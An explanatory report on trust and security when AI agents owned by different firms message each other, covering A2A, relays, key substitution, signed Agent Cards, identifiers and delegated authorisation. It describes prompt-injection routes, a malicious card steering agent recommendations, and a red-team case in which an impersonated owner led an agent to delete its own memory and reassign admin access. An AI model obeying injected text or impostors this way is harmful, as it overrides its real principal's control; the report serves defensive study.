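# Security and Trust in Direct Messaging Between AI Agents with Different Owners

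## What changes when agents with different owners message each other directly?

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that plans and takes actions, here on behalf of a person or organisation, its principal. Within one company, the same people choose an agent's model, set its permissions and read its logs. When the agent messages a counterparty, an agent under someone else's control, its principal sees only the counterparty's replies and has no control over the counterparty's model or permissions. Often there is also no central operator, a single body that can admit, identify, monitor and expel every participant, as the company behind a chat app can. Email has worked without one for decades, and many of the problems with agents have precedents there. But an agent may act on a message, for example by placing an order, within a second of reading it, without a person first deciding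 what to do.

Suppose a manufacturer is running short of bearings, and its purchasing agent asks a parts supplier's sales agent for a quotation for 4,000 of them. The two companies have never dealt with each other. The message passes through a relay, which is a server that stores or forwards messages between agents. A third company runs the relay.

The two agents need a common format for requests and responses, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for that. Google published it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. The current version, 1.0, was frozen on 12 March 2026, according to the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). In August 2026 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts.

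A2A carries messages between agents, while the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to its tools and data. The supplier's sales agent might look up stock levels in a database through MCP, while the purchasing agent asks the sales agent for a quotation through A2A. Unlike a database, which runs the query it gets, a sales agent can ask a question back, refuse, hand part of the work to another agent, or arrive at a price in a way that nobody outside the supplier can inspect. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this opacity keeps each firm's internals private but makes debugging, verification and the assignment of liability harder. One exchange normally involves both protocols, so text that a stranger sends over A2A can influence a tool call over MCP.

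### One message, from lookup to quotation

The purchasing agent starts at a registry, a directory for finding agents by name or capability. A2A has no standard registry. According to the second part of *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), an agent either tries a fixed path on a domain it already knows or queries a curated catalogue, which the developer has to choose. The catalogue's operator learns that someone at the manufacturer's network address is looking for bearings. The operator also decides which suppliers appear in the results and in what order.

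The manufacturer's agent uses the supplier's domain to fetch the Agent Card, in which the supplier lists its agent's skills, its addresses and the forms of authentication it accepts. The request goes to the supplier's own web server or its hosting company's. Cards are normally public, so the server can log little beyond the caller's network address and the time. The addresses are listed in order of preference, and the client uses the first one it can. Here that address belongs to the relay company, which the supplier chose and the manufacturer accepts by following the card. AG2's *Card Signing*, the documentation of an agent framework, warns that anyone who can replace the card can send the manufacturer's messages to a different host or delete the requirement to authenticate. Suppliers can sign their cards to guard against this.

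Next, the purchasing agent composes its request on a machine that the manufacturer owns or rents. The request may hold text, files, links or structured data. If the manufacturer also rents the language model, the model's provider processes the text before the request is sent. It is easy to forget that the provider can therefore read the message.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes a client, which makes requests, and a server, which processes them, among its core concepts, but no intermediary. The relay therefore has to act as a server towards the manufacturer and as a client towards the supplier. It decrypts the incoming connection, identifies the recipient, and opens a second encrypted connection to the supplier. In between, the part numbers, the quantity and any target price are in plain text on a machine that belongs to neither party. Encrypting the contents so that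 only the supplier could read them would prevent this, but the relay would still handle metadata that shows who messages whom, when, how often and at what length.

The supplier's sales agent can send a single direct reply or open a task, which is a unit of work with an identifier and a state. For a quotation, it is more likely to open a task. The task is marked "working" while the agent works on it. If the agent needs a delivery date, the state changes to show that input is required. If it needs a credential or a human's approval, the state shows that authorisation is required. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The manufacturer can follow these states, but it does not learn which model or tools the sales agent uses, or what instructions the supplier gave it.

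The purchasing agent can follow the work in three ways. It can ask for the state at intervals, which works even from behind a firewall that blocks all incoming traffic. It can hold a connection open and receive updates as they happen. Or it can register a webhook, an address of its own to which the other side sends updates. With a webhook, the manufacturer has to run a machine that accepts calls from outside, and the other side's server has to call an address that a stranger supplied. Ghumare explains that the sending server should refuse to call private network addresses, because a hostile client could otherwise use it to probe an internal network. The receiver must check that the task is one it created.

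The finished quotation, called an "artifact" in A2A, returns through the relay. The relay's operator can read the supplier's price, just as it read the request. The quotation then enters the purchasing agent's model, and the agent decides what to do.

### Keys, signatures and text that acts as an instruction

Most defences against meddling along this route rely on key pairs. An agent or its owner generates two mathematically linked numbers, keeps one secret (the private key) and gives the other (the public key) to anyone who wants it. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

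A digital signature is a value that the sender computes from a message and its own private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if a single character of the message has changed. A successful check shows that the holder of the private key signed this exact text, but not who that holder is. Ghumare makes the same point about cards, advising readers to verify the signature and then decide separately whether they would give work to the organisation behind the key.

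To encrypt a message, the sender uses the recipient's public key, in practice to agree on a temporary shared key, and only the holder of the matching private key can recover the text. Encryption in transit, which on the web means the TLS protocol, protects one connection between two machines. Our message crosses two connections, and the relay sits at the end of the first, so the relay can read it. With end-to-end encryption, the purchasing agent encrypts the message for the supplier's agent, and the relay passes on text it can't read. A2A's designers relied on standard web security, so owners who want end-to-end encryption have to add a further layer. Xiong and colleagues place secure messaging in separate projects such as SLIM.

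End-to-end encryption is vulnerable when the agents first exchange keys. If the purchasing agent gets the supplier's public key from the relay, the relay can substitute its own key, read each message, and re-encrypt it for the supplier without either agent noticing. Whoever hosts an agent or its model can also read the messages, because a language model has to work on readable text.

Cryptography does not prevent prompt injection, in which an agent treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. A valid signature proves only that the text arrived unaltered. A language model receives its owner's orders and a stranger's message as one stream of text, with no reliable barrier between them. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) describes the result as a model that disregards its original instructions, leading to leaked data or unauthorised tool use. The injected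 text can be in a quotation, an attached drawing or the Agent Card, whose skill descriptions go straight into the client's model.

### Four ways to connect two agents

The relay in the example is one arrangement among several. The table assumes encryption in transit and nothing more.

| Arrangement | Who can block messages | Who can read them | Who can impersonate an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct connection | Either owner; network, hosting and domain-name companies | The two owners and their hosts | Whoever takes over an owner's domain or steals its credentials |
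| One shared relay | The relay's operator, for everybody at once | The operator, in addition to the two owners | The operator, in either direction |
| Federated servers (each owner picks a server, and the servers talk to one another, as in email) | The server on either side, for its own users or against a whole other server | Both servers on the route | Each server, for its own users |
| Peer-to-peer (agents find and reach one another without fixed servers) | Network companies; peers that withhold lookup results or refuse to forward | The two owners, plus any peer at which an encrypted connection ends | Anyone who can pass off a new key as the supplier's |

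With end-to-end encryption, there is almost no difference between the four arrangements in who can read messages. Only the two ends keep access to the text, provided each has the other's true key. Under the same condition, signatures largely remove the differences in who can impersonate an agent. Cryptography doesn't help with blocking, because a relay can drop every message from the manufacturer without reading them.

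An arrangement can be better for having another party that can block agents. The relay's operator can cut off the purchasing agent arbitrarily, but it can also cut off a swindler for every customer at once. With direct connections, each supplier has to find out about the swindler for itself. Firms also have practical reasons to want a relay, such as when their agents are offline at night or sit behind a strict firewall.

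### What an owner loses on the way out

How agents are connected does not determine who sets the rules. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study commissioned by the Australian government, sorts deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. If the manufacturer had also owned the sales agent, a manager who distrusted its prices could have read its logs, rewritten its instructions or switched it off. The owner trusts the agents because it knows their provenance.

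Under federated governance, several organisations accept a shared set of rules, either by agreement among themselves or from a mediating party such as a marketplace. The manufacturer can no longer inspect, correct or stop the supplier's sales agent, but it can ask the marketplace to enforce the terms the supplier accepted. The two firms' interests also now diverge, since the supplier's agent has good reason to hold out for a higher price.

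In open environments, that recourse is also unavailable, because there are no common terms to invoke and nobody can expel the counterparty. Reid and colleagues make distrust the default here, with every interaction contained and verified, though participants may build a baseline of voluntary standards and public infrastructure. The manufacturer still controls what its own agent accepts, discloses and spends, and whether it answers at all.

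"Federated" can describe either how messages are carried or how the exchange is governed. Federated servers can carry messages between strangers who share no rules, and a single relay can host a strictly governed marketplace. The tier of the bearings order depends on the relay company's terms. The order is under federated governance if the company vets its customers and holds them to a contract, and in the open if it carries messages for anyone with an address. Reid and colleagues stress that an organisation's deployment decisions, not its technical capability, determine its tier. For example, a manager who lets the purchasing agent write to unknown suppliers moves it to a more open tier without changing its code.

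It is hard to say how much agent traffic already crosses between owners. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported that more than 150 organisations supported A2A, up from just over 50 a year earlier, and that it was in production use in supply chains, finance and insurance. Microsoft (2026) has built version 1.0 of the protocol into its Agent Framework. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) describes a case that does cross owners, in which Huawei uses A2A between its phone assistant and the agents inside other companies' apps. Tencent's WeChat is among the first big apps to integrate.

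These accounts come from the standard's promoters, and a company can support a standard without using it much. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) counted only 5 of 22 AI firms as users. Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026, found that businesses rarely design agents to coordinate even internally, and that they tightly script their public-facing agents. They consulted only a selection of businesses, so agents may coordinate more in other parts of the market. Still, firms probably make little use of the standard with strangers so far, and the bearings order is closer to what they are preparing for than to what they do every day.

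### Six questions about one message

Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, put three specialist agents behind A2A for use within the company. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* reports their finding that the protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough provenance for a second person to check the answer. The software could identify the calling agent but not the person it was acting for. Between companies there are more such distinctions, and it is easy to confuse one with another.

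Suppose the supplier's sales agent receives the request for 4,000 bearings with a valid signature. The signature ties the request to a key, but the sales agent needs further evidence that the key belongs to the manufacturer's agent. It also has to establish whom the sender is buying for, because a purchasing service may buy for a dozen manufacturers through one agent, and then the agent's identity does not settle who will pay. Finally, it has to check what the sender is authorized to do, because the manufacturer may have let its agent collect quotations but not commit to an order.

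"With whose permission?" asks whether the recipient has consented to contact. Authority comes from the sender's principal, so a fully authorised purchasing agent may still be writing to a supplier that never agreed to hear from it. "Is it safe to act on?" is a further question because a genuine, authorised and welcome request can still include a drawing from a fourth company with a hostile instruction in its notes. The answer to "Who else can see it?" depends on the relay, the hosts and the model providers along the route, all of which may be able to read the exchange even if the supplier has settled the other five questions to its satisfaction.

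## How can two agents that have never met establish who is who?

Suppose the purchasing agent and the sales agent encrypt everything end to end and sign every message. Neither has the other's public key yet, so each asks a directory that the relay company runs. If that company is dishonest, or an intruder controls its server, it can carry out a key substitution:

1. The relay generates two key pairs of its own. When the purchasing agent asks for the supplier's public key, the relay returns the public half of the first pair.
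2. When the sales agent asks for the manufacturer's public key, the relay returns the public half of the second pair.
3. The purchasing agent signs its request for 4,000 bearings and encrypts it with the key it has on file for the supplier. The relay holds the matching private key, so it decrypts the request and reads it.
4. The relay signs the text again, with or without changes, using the private half of the second pair. It encrypts the result with the supplier's true public key and sends it on.
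5. The sales agent decrypts the request and checks the signature against the key it has on file for the manufacturer. The check succeeds. The quotation goes back the same way, and the relay can change the price or the bank account on it.

Neither agent can detect this from the messages, because each checks signatures against a key that came from the relay. The two firms would discover the fraud if they compared keys, because the supplier would see that the key the manufacturer has on file is not its own. They might also discover it in a dispute over the price, when the manufacturer's real key failed to verify the order the supplier presented, but by then the bearings would have shipped.

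Two agents that have never met have no reliable way to link a key to a party. Establishing that first link is called trust bootstrapping. Every method of doing it depends on something outside the relay's control, such as a phone line, a domain name or a third party that knows both firms.

### Trusting the first key

The simplest method, called trust on first use, is to accept whatever key arrives first, store it, and raise an alarm if it ever changes. Administrators who log in to remote servers over SSH have worked this way for decades, usually accepting the server's key fingerprint without checking it. The method proves that today's counterparty holds the same key as the one in the first exchange, but it doesn't establish who that first counterparty was.

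The manufacturer therefore has to trust whoever carried the first exchange. If a relay turns dishonest in the second month, it can't substitute a key without setting off the alarm. But a relay that was dishonest from the start can keep reading messages as long as it intercepts every later one, because the first genuine message to get past it would fail the signature check.

A supplier that has replaced its server triggers the same changed-key warning as an attacker, and people who see many harmless warnings start to dismiss them. An owner can at least decide beforehand how its agent responds to a changed key. If the model decides case by case, a plausible explanation from the counterparty may be enough to make it accept the new key.

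The method also fails if the agent loses its record of the first key. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) reported such a case in *Agents of Chaos* in February. They ran six agents on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, four with the model Kimi K2.5 and two with Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, persistent memory, an email account, access to the chat platform Discord and the ability to run commands. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them. The aim was to find vulnerabilities, and a single example is enough to show that one exists, so the study gives no failure rates.

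One of the researchers asked an agent named Ash for sensitive information about other users, and Ash refused and referred the researcher to its owner, Chris. The researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash checked the account's user ID, which stays the same when the display name changes, and refused again. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash could not access the earlier conversation or its recorded suspicions there, and it accepted the researcher as Chris. On the researcher's instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory, its tool settings and its records of the people it dealt with. The researcher was also able to rename the agent and reassign administrative access.

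Several researchers had failed to impersonate the owner before anyone found this route, so the case shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's standing instructions. They add that this works only on platforms with such IDs and gets harder as agents move between platforms.

The impostor in this case was a person posing as an owner, but an agent has the same problem if it keeps a counterparty's key only in the current conversation, because every new session is then a first contact. The manufacturer would do better to keep its list of suppliers and their keys in ordinary software outside the model. That software can reject a message with the wrong key before the model reads it.

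### Comparing a short code

The two firms can detect a substituted key by comparing keys over a channel that the relay doesn't control, such as the phone. A public key is tedious to read aloud, so each side's software computes a short code from the two public keys, and an employee at each firm reads it out.

Call the true keys M for the manufacturer and S for the supplier. After a substitution, the manufacturer's software computes its code from M and the relay's first key, R1, while the supplier's software computes its code from the relay's second key, R2, and S. To escape notice, the relay needs the two codes to match:

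code(M, R1) = code(R2, S)

A 20-bit code has 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible values and can be written as four characters from a 32-symbol alphabet. If the relay picks R1 and R2 at random, its chance of a match is one in 1,048,576.

But a relay that sees both true keys before it has to deliver a false one can search for false keys that produce matching codes. If it generates 1,024 candidates each for R1 and R2, it has 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 combinations, and on average one of them produces a match. An ordinary computer can generate the 2,048 keys in about a second, so without a further precaution the 20-bit code gives almost no protection.

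The precaution is for each agent to commit to its key by first sending only a hash of it, a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the key or find a different key that matches. Each agent reveals its key only after receiving the other side's hash, and checks that the key it then receives matches that hash. The relay therefore has to choose R1 before it learns M, and R2 before it learns S. It can let the supplier reveal its key first, and so learn which code the supplier will read out, but it still has to commit to R1 without knowing M. Whatever it chooses, the codes have one chance in 1,048,576 of matching, and it can't try a second key because that key wouldn't match the hash it sent.

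A commitment is useful only if it hides a value the relay doesn't already have. If the manufacturer has published its key, the relay can look it up and search for a match as before. The agents should therefore also commit to a fresh random number or a temporary key, and compute the code from that and their permanent keys.

The odds also apply to each attempt, which matters more for software than for people. An employee who hears the wrong code will probably stop and ask why, but two agents comparing codes automatically over a second network might treat a mismatch as a transmission fault and try again. At a thousand retries a second, the relay would have an even chance of success after about twelve minutes. Agents should therefore end the exchange after a mismatch and alert a person.

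A matching code shows that the parties at the two ends of the phone call hold each other's keys. Each firm still has to trust that it has reached the right company. If the phone number came from the relay's directory, a dishonest relay could have supplied a false one, and a familiar voice is weaker evidence now that software can imitate one. The call also takes some of the time the firms hoped to save by using agents. It is worth making to a supplier of 4,000 bearings a month, but hardly to each of fifty firms that get a single request for a price.

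### A signed card on the owner's domain

A2A identifies agents mainly by domain name, since the manufacturer's agent fetches the Agent Card from the supplier's own website. The site's TLS certificate comes from a certificate authority, a company that checks who controls a domain and whose keys come preinstalled in browsers and operating systems. To identify the supplier, the manufacturer relies on the certificate authority, the domain-name system and the supplier's hosting company, but not on the relay.

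That protects a card only on its way from the supplier's website. A signature also protects a copy that comes from a registry or a cache. To sign, the supplier sets aside the signature field, puts the rest of the card into a standard form so that the same content always gives the same bytes, and signs the result. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* leaves a good deal of this to the owners:

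| Status in A2A 1.0 | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Required | Encrypted connections in production; the standard form before signing; an algorithm and a key identifier in each signature; no use of expired or revoked keys |
| Recommended | That clients check the server's TLS certificate, and verify at least one signature before trusting a card |
| Permitted | Signing at all; several signatures on one card; a web address where clients can fetch the key; a client's own store of trusted keys |
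| Omitted | Any rule that the key's address must belong to the card's domain; any channel for announcing that a key is revoked |

An unsigned card therefore conforms to the standard. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure, describes the resulting assurance as a baseline that applies only where agents choose to sign. The paper cites the specification as it stood on 2 November.

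Without a rule about the key's address, the relay's trick works again. Someone who replaces the supplier's card can sign the false one with their own key and give an address on their own server. If a client fetches the key from that address, the signature will verify. To prevent this, the client must accept only keys that it already trusts or keys from the domain it meant to reach. The software kits for A2A include functions for signing and checking, as the Agentic AI Foundation notes, but these functions don't determine whose keys to accept. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a vendor's guide, leaves four decisions to the operator: which issuers to accept, how to obtain keys, which algorithms to allow, and what to do when someone revokes a key or a card.

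Good figures on how many owners sign their Agent Cards are hard to find, partly because so few cards exist. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) probed 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains. It covered registered domains, so it probably missed cards on subdomains or behind a login. API Evangelist, which reports on how companies publish their software interfaces, graded 65 published cards and found only ten readable. The others had fields in the wrong structure or nothing at the standard path, and a client can't check the signature on a card it can't read. Developers' informal checks of a few cards at a time suggest that hardly anyone signs, but the samples are too small to support a percentage.

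Even a validly signed card proves only that it comes from whoever controls a particular domain. Suppose the supplier's website is harlowbearings.example. A swindler can register harlow-bearings.example, obtain a genuine certificate for it, and publish a signed card there. The card will pass every check because it does come from harlow-bearings.example, but the checks don't establish whether that domain belongs to the company the manufacturer had in mind. To establish that, the manufacturer needs the exact domain from a source it already trusts, such as a trade register or an old invoice. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues consider this attack easy because domains are cheap, the path for cards is public, and the attacker doesn't have to break into anything.

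Proof of control doesn't expose a dishonest owner either. A real bearings company can sign its card, take a deposit and deliver nothing. Two reviewers in the same study read all 310 cards and agreed to label 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card contained an instruction for agents to make the publisher's own product their top recommendation. The publisher could have put a valid signature on that card.

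So far the card has identified only the supplier. The sales agent also needs to know who is writing to it, and A2A helps less with this. The server must authenticate every request by the methods on its card, but the client has to obtain its credentials beforehand, outside the protocol, and two strangers have no way to do that. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes that callers publish a card too. This "Signature Agent Card", which is separate from A2A's card, describes an automated caller that signs its web requests, and lists its identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. The proposal is a draft of 27 October 2026 by engineers at Cloudflare and Amazon, and is not yet a standard. If the manufacturer published such a card on its own domain, the supplier could check a first request much as the manufacturer checks the supplier's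 card. Lookalike domains would be a problem here too.

### Identifiers made from keys

A firm can lose its domain by forgetting to renew it, and whoever registers it next can publish cards there. A self-certifying identifier avoids this dependence on a domain because the owner derives it from the public key, for example by hashing the key. Anyone who has the identifier can check whether a key belongs to it without asking a directory. If the relay offers a different key, that key's hash won't match the identifier.

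But the manufacturer still has to learn which identifier belongs to the supplier. The identifier is a string of random-looking characters, and if it comes from the relay, the relay can substitute one made from its own key. The method works well when the identifier comes from a more trustworthy source, such as a printed catalogue or a signed contract. After that, it requires no trust in a third party. However, an identifier made directly from a key lasts only as long as the key, so if the supplier loses the private key, it also loses the identifier and any reputation it had built under it.

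Decentralised identifiers (DIDs), which the World Wide Web Consortium standardised in 2022, give several such schemes a common format. A DID is a short text that names a method and leads to a document with the owner's current keys. The proof it provides depends on the method. With did:key, the key is part of the identifier, so it has the strengths and weaknesses of self-certification. With did:web, the document sits on a website, so the identifier is as reliable as the domain and equally open to lookalikes. Other methods record keys on a blockchain, as the agent registry ERC-8004 does for agents on Ethereum. An owner can then change keys and keep the same identifier, but anyone who reads the record has to trust the blockchain's rules and the software that reads it. "Decentralised" describes who runs the system, not whether a DID's owner is honest, and a swindler can obtain a DID as easily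 as a genuine supplier can.

### Issuers and common contacts

Someone must check a company before a key can be linked to it. A recognised issuer, such as a trade register or an industry association, can examine the supplier's papers and sign a credential stating that a key belongs to that registered firm. The manufacturer needs the issuer's public key in advance, but can use that one key to verify the credentials of every firm the issuer has checked. A lookalike domain is much less useful to a fraudster here, because they would have to deceive the issuer as well.

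Anyone who receives the supplier's credential could copy it and present it as their own, so the sales agent must also prove that it holds the private key. The purchasing agent sends it a fresh random number, the sales agent signs the number, and the purchasing agent checks the signature against the public key in the credential. A 2026 draft submitted to the IETF, the body that publishes internet standards, added this kind of proof to Agent Cards under the name "key binding". A later document has replaced the draft.

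The manufacturer has to trust the issuer to be careful and secure, and an issuer can fail at either. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued false certificates for Google's domains and others, and somebody used them to intercept the traffic of internet users in Iran. Browsers that trusted DigiNotar generally accepted the certificates, but Google's Chrome didn't, because it had its own list of acceptable keys for Google's domains. The attack came to light when Chrome warned a user in Iran. A credential can also go out of date, such as when a firm is sold. The manufacturer can ask the issuer whether a credential is still valid, but then the issuer learns which firms are about to do business with each other. And a credential that identifies the manufacturer doesn't show that its agent may place an order. The agent needs separate proof that the manufacturer has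 delegated that authority to it.

A common contact can do the same job on a smaller scale. Suppose a steel mill has dealt with both firms for years and has both keys on file. It sends each firm the other's key in a signed message, and each firm checks the signature with the mill's key, which it already has. A valid signature shows that the mill vouches for the link between key and company. This method doesn't require a public authority, and the mill probably knows more about the supplier than a trade register records.

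The introduction is reliable only if the mill's records are correct. If a dishonest relay substituted a false key when the mill and the supplier first made contact, and the mill accepted it without checking, the mill will pass on the false key with a valid signature. A longer chain of introductions also makes an error more likely. If each contact is right 95 times in 100, independently of the others, all three contacts in a chain will be right about 86 times in 100. Two introductions are better than one only if the contacts learned the key in different ways. Introductions are also rare for firms at the edge of a market, and a newcomer may have nobody to introduce it.

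### Public logs of keys

DigiNotar's false certificates worked partly because the owners of the domains couldn't see them. A public log of keys addresses that problem. Its operator records every link between a name and a key, and can't remove an entry unnoticed. Agents accept a key only if it comes with proof that it is in the log. The supplier's software watches the log and raises an alarm if a key that the supplier didn't create appears under the supplier's name.

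The proof is short because the operator arranges the entries in a tree of hashes. It hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left, which it signs and publishes. Changing any entry would change that final hash. To prove that a key is in a log of 1,048,576 entries, the operator supplies only 20 hashes, one for each level of the tree, which the purchasing agent uses to recompute the final hash.

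A dishonest directory can still enter a false key for the supplier in such a log, but the entry is public, so the supplier can find it. By then, the purchasing agent may already have sent its target price. The method also fails if the supplier doesn't watch the log, and small firms rarely will unless someone does it for them.

The operator could also keep two versions of the directory, and show the manufacturer the one with the false key and the supplier the one without it. Each version would pass its own checks. To catch this, either the two sides have to compare their final hashes over a channel the operator doesn't control, or independent witnesses have to sign each final hash after checking that it extends the last one. With witnesses, the two sides trust that the operator and the witnesses aren't all colluding, instead of trusting the directory alone.

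Website certificates already work this way. Under Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers developed after the DigiNotar affair, the main browsers expect evidence that a certificate is in public logs. The supplier can search those logs today for certificates on domains that resemble its own. A certificate for harlow-bearings.example would appear there, often before the swindler had written to anyone.

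### Changing, losing and recovering a key

Owners sometimes have to replace keys, and each replacement looks at first like an attack. While the supplier still has its old key, it can use that key to sign the new one. A2A allows several signatures on one card for this purpose. AG2's software accepts a card if at least one signature verifies, so a supplier can sign with both keys during the changeover, and clients that trust either one will still accept the card.

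After a theft, the same tolerance lets the thief use the old key to sign cards that clients will accept until they stop trusting that key. A2A forbids the use of revoked keys but gives clients no way to learn that a key has been revoked. Clients may also use stored copies of cards, because the specification recommends caching them for as long as the server allows. If the supplier's server allows a day, some clients will keep using the old card for up to a day after the supplier replaces it.

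An owner that has lost its private key is worse off, since it can't sign a handover at all. Its counterparties can't tell it from a stranger using its name, and a cautious agent will refuse to deal with it. Shapira and colleagues tested a similar case. A researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and saying that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. The claim was false, and both agents correctly refused to cooperate.

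The agents' reasons were weaker than the result. They asked Andy's Discord account to confirm that it was genuine, although an impostor in control of that account would have given the same answer. Each then treated the other's agreement as further support, though both were relying on the same account. They also rejected every other proof the researcher offered. Doug argued that accepting methods the stranger controlled would let the stranger decide what counted as proof. That is sound, but as the study points out, it leaves an owner who really is locked out with no way to regain access.

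The owner can solve this by deciding in advance what proof a replacement key will require. When the supplier first publishes its key, it can also publish the hash of a second key that it keeps offline. Only a key that matches the hash can then replace the first one, so a thief who steals the first key from the server can't take over the identity. Alternatively, the supplier can name five people and require any three of them to sign a replacement. This still works if two of them lose their keys, but any three could conspire to take over the identity. Or an issuer can check the company again and certify a new key, ideally after a waiting period in which the holder of the old key can object.

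Whoever can restore a lost identity can also steal it. If the supplier's hosting company will reset the signing key for anyone who can read the sales manager's email, an attacker who breaks into that mailbox can impersonate the sales agent.

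## How can an agent show whom it acts for and what it may do?

Even after the sales agent has verified the manufacturer's key, it can't tell which program sent the request for 4,000 bearings, or whether the manufacturer allows that program to spend money. An owner can avoid the problem by giving the agent the owner's password, but then the agent can do everything the owner can, and a counterparty can't tell the two apart. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that NIST, the US standards agency, has noticed people oversharing their credentials with agents.

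### Four identities behind one request

OAuth, the standard that lets an application read someone's calendar without their password, gives identifiers to client software. Engineers have not always been clear about whether such an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the working group that maintains OAuth discussed these identifiers with WIMSE, a group that works on identities for running software, in a joint session at the IETF 127 standards meeting in November 2026.

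That hardly mattered when a client was a single server that ran for years. But McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile*, describes agent platforms that run many copies at once under one identifier. If one copy places a bad order, the identifier doesn't show which copy it was. The company that runs the software and the principal it acts for have identities of their own, so a single request can involve four:

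| Identity | In the bearings example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Software product | A purchasing program that a software firm sells to many manufacturers | Which customer is using it (a swindler can buy the same program) |
| Running instance | The copy that started this morning to restock bearings | Whom it buys for, and what it may spend |
| Operator | The cloud company that runs the copy | Which of its customers is behind the request |
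| Principal | The manufacturer | Which of its agents is writing, and whether that agent may place orders |

The supplier needs different identities for different purposes. If someone steals one instance's key, the supplier has to block that instance without blocking all of the manufacturer's agents. If nobody pays the invoice, the supplier needs to know who the principal is. Reid and colleagues describe how the link between agent and principal gets lost inside a company, for example when several people share one service account, or when one agent serves several principals and nobody records which one each task was for.

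Knowing all four identities still doesn't establish what the agent may do. Flanagan points out that knowing which software made a request is very little help in deciding whether to allow it. An agent can also prove that it has authority without naming the person who granted it. Engineers have built authorisation systems on each of these observations.

### Permission from an authorisation server

In OAuth, the purchasing agent first proves its identity to the manufacturer's authorisation server. The server then looks up what that agent may do and issues an access token, a short text that lists the permissions and an expiry time.

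The supplier has no reason to accept a token from a server it doesn't know. *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) therefore proposes using token exchange, an existing OAuth extension. The manufacturer's side presents its token and requests one valid at the supplier. The supplier's side then issues a short-lived token limited to the task. The framework also requires tokens to identify the agent and its principal separately, so that the supplier can apply a rule such as "this agent may request quotes when it acts for this manufacturer".

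Token exchange depends on an earlier agreement, because the supplier's server has to know and trust the manufacturer's. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a draft standard from August, points out that two organisations generally have no such agreement. In longer chains, where one agent passes authority to a second, the rule that the second can't have more authority than the first is often only the issuer's policy. An outsider who receives the token can't check whether the issuer followed it.

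Engineers are still working out how to fit OAuth to agents. The IETF (2026) minutes of a June WIMSE meeting refer, under delegated authorisation, to a "maze of OAuth specs", some of which are not yet standards. The OAuth group met online several times in September to re-examine old assumptions. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, warns that discussing a proposal there doesn't make it a standard. *AI-Auth* (2026) takes the conservative view that an agent is a workload like any other program, and that existing standards can identify it and carry its user's delegation.

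### Permission that can only shrink

A capability token is a signed grant that states what its holder may do. The supplier reads the token and checks who signed it, so it doesn't have to look up the agent in a database. The holder can pass on part of its authority by adding a second signed grant, without asking the manufacturer's server. Existing formats such as Biscuit and UCAN work this way but differ in detail.

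Suppose the manufacturer permits its purchasing agent to place orders up to $10,000 until Friday. The agent starts a sub-agent to collect prices and gives it permission to request quotes only. Call the manufacturer's key M, the purchasing agent's key P and the sub-agent's key Q. The supplier receives two grants and a request:

| Link | Contents | What the supplier checks |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer to purchasing agent | The holder of P may request quotes and place orders up to $10,000 until Friday, and may delegate once | M, which the supplier has verified separately, made the signature; the grant is still valid |
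| Purchasing agent to sub-agent | The holder of Q may request quotes until Wednesday | P made the signature; the first grant allows delegation; the second grant stays within its limits |
| Sub-agent to supplier | A request to quote for 4,000 bearings | Q made the signature; the request is recent and meant for this supplier; both grants allow it |

The sub-agent's authority is the overlap of the two grants:

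(quotes, orders up to $10,000, until Friday) ∩ (quotes, until Wednesday) = (quotes, until Wednesday)

If the sub-agent tries to place an $8,000 order, the supplier refuses it, even though the manufacturer's limit is higher. The purchasing agent can place the same order itself on Thursday. If the purchasing agent wrote "orders up to $50,000" into the sub-agent's grant, its signature would be valid, but the supplier would still refuse an order above $10,000 because the purchasing agent can't grant more authority than it has.

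The chain doesn't limit total spending. The purchasing agent could place an $8,000 order with each of three suppliers, and each supplier would see a valid grant and an order below the limit. The manufacturer would owe $24,000. To cap the total, the manufacturer has to approve each order on its own server, or divide the budget into separate grants that each name one supplier.

### Stolen tokens

Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. In the bearings example, the relay decrypts the connection from the manufacturer. If the purchasing agent sends a bearer token with its request, the relay's operator can copy the token and place orders in the manufacturer's name.

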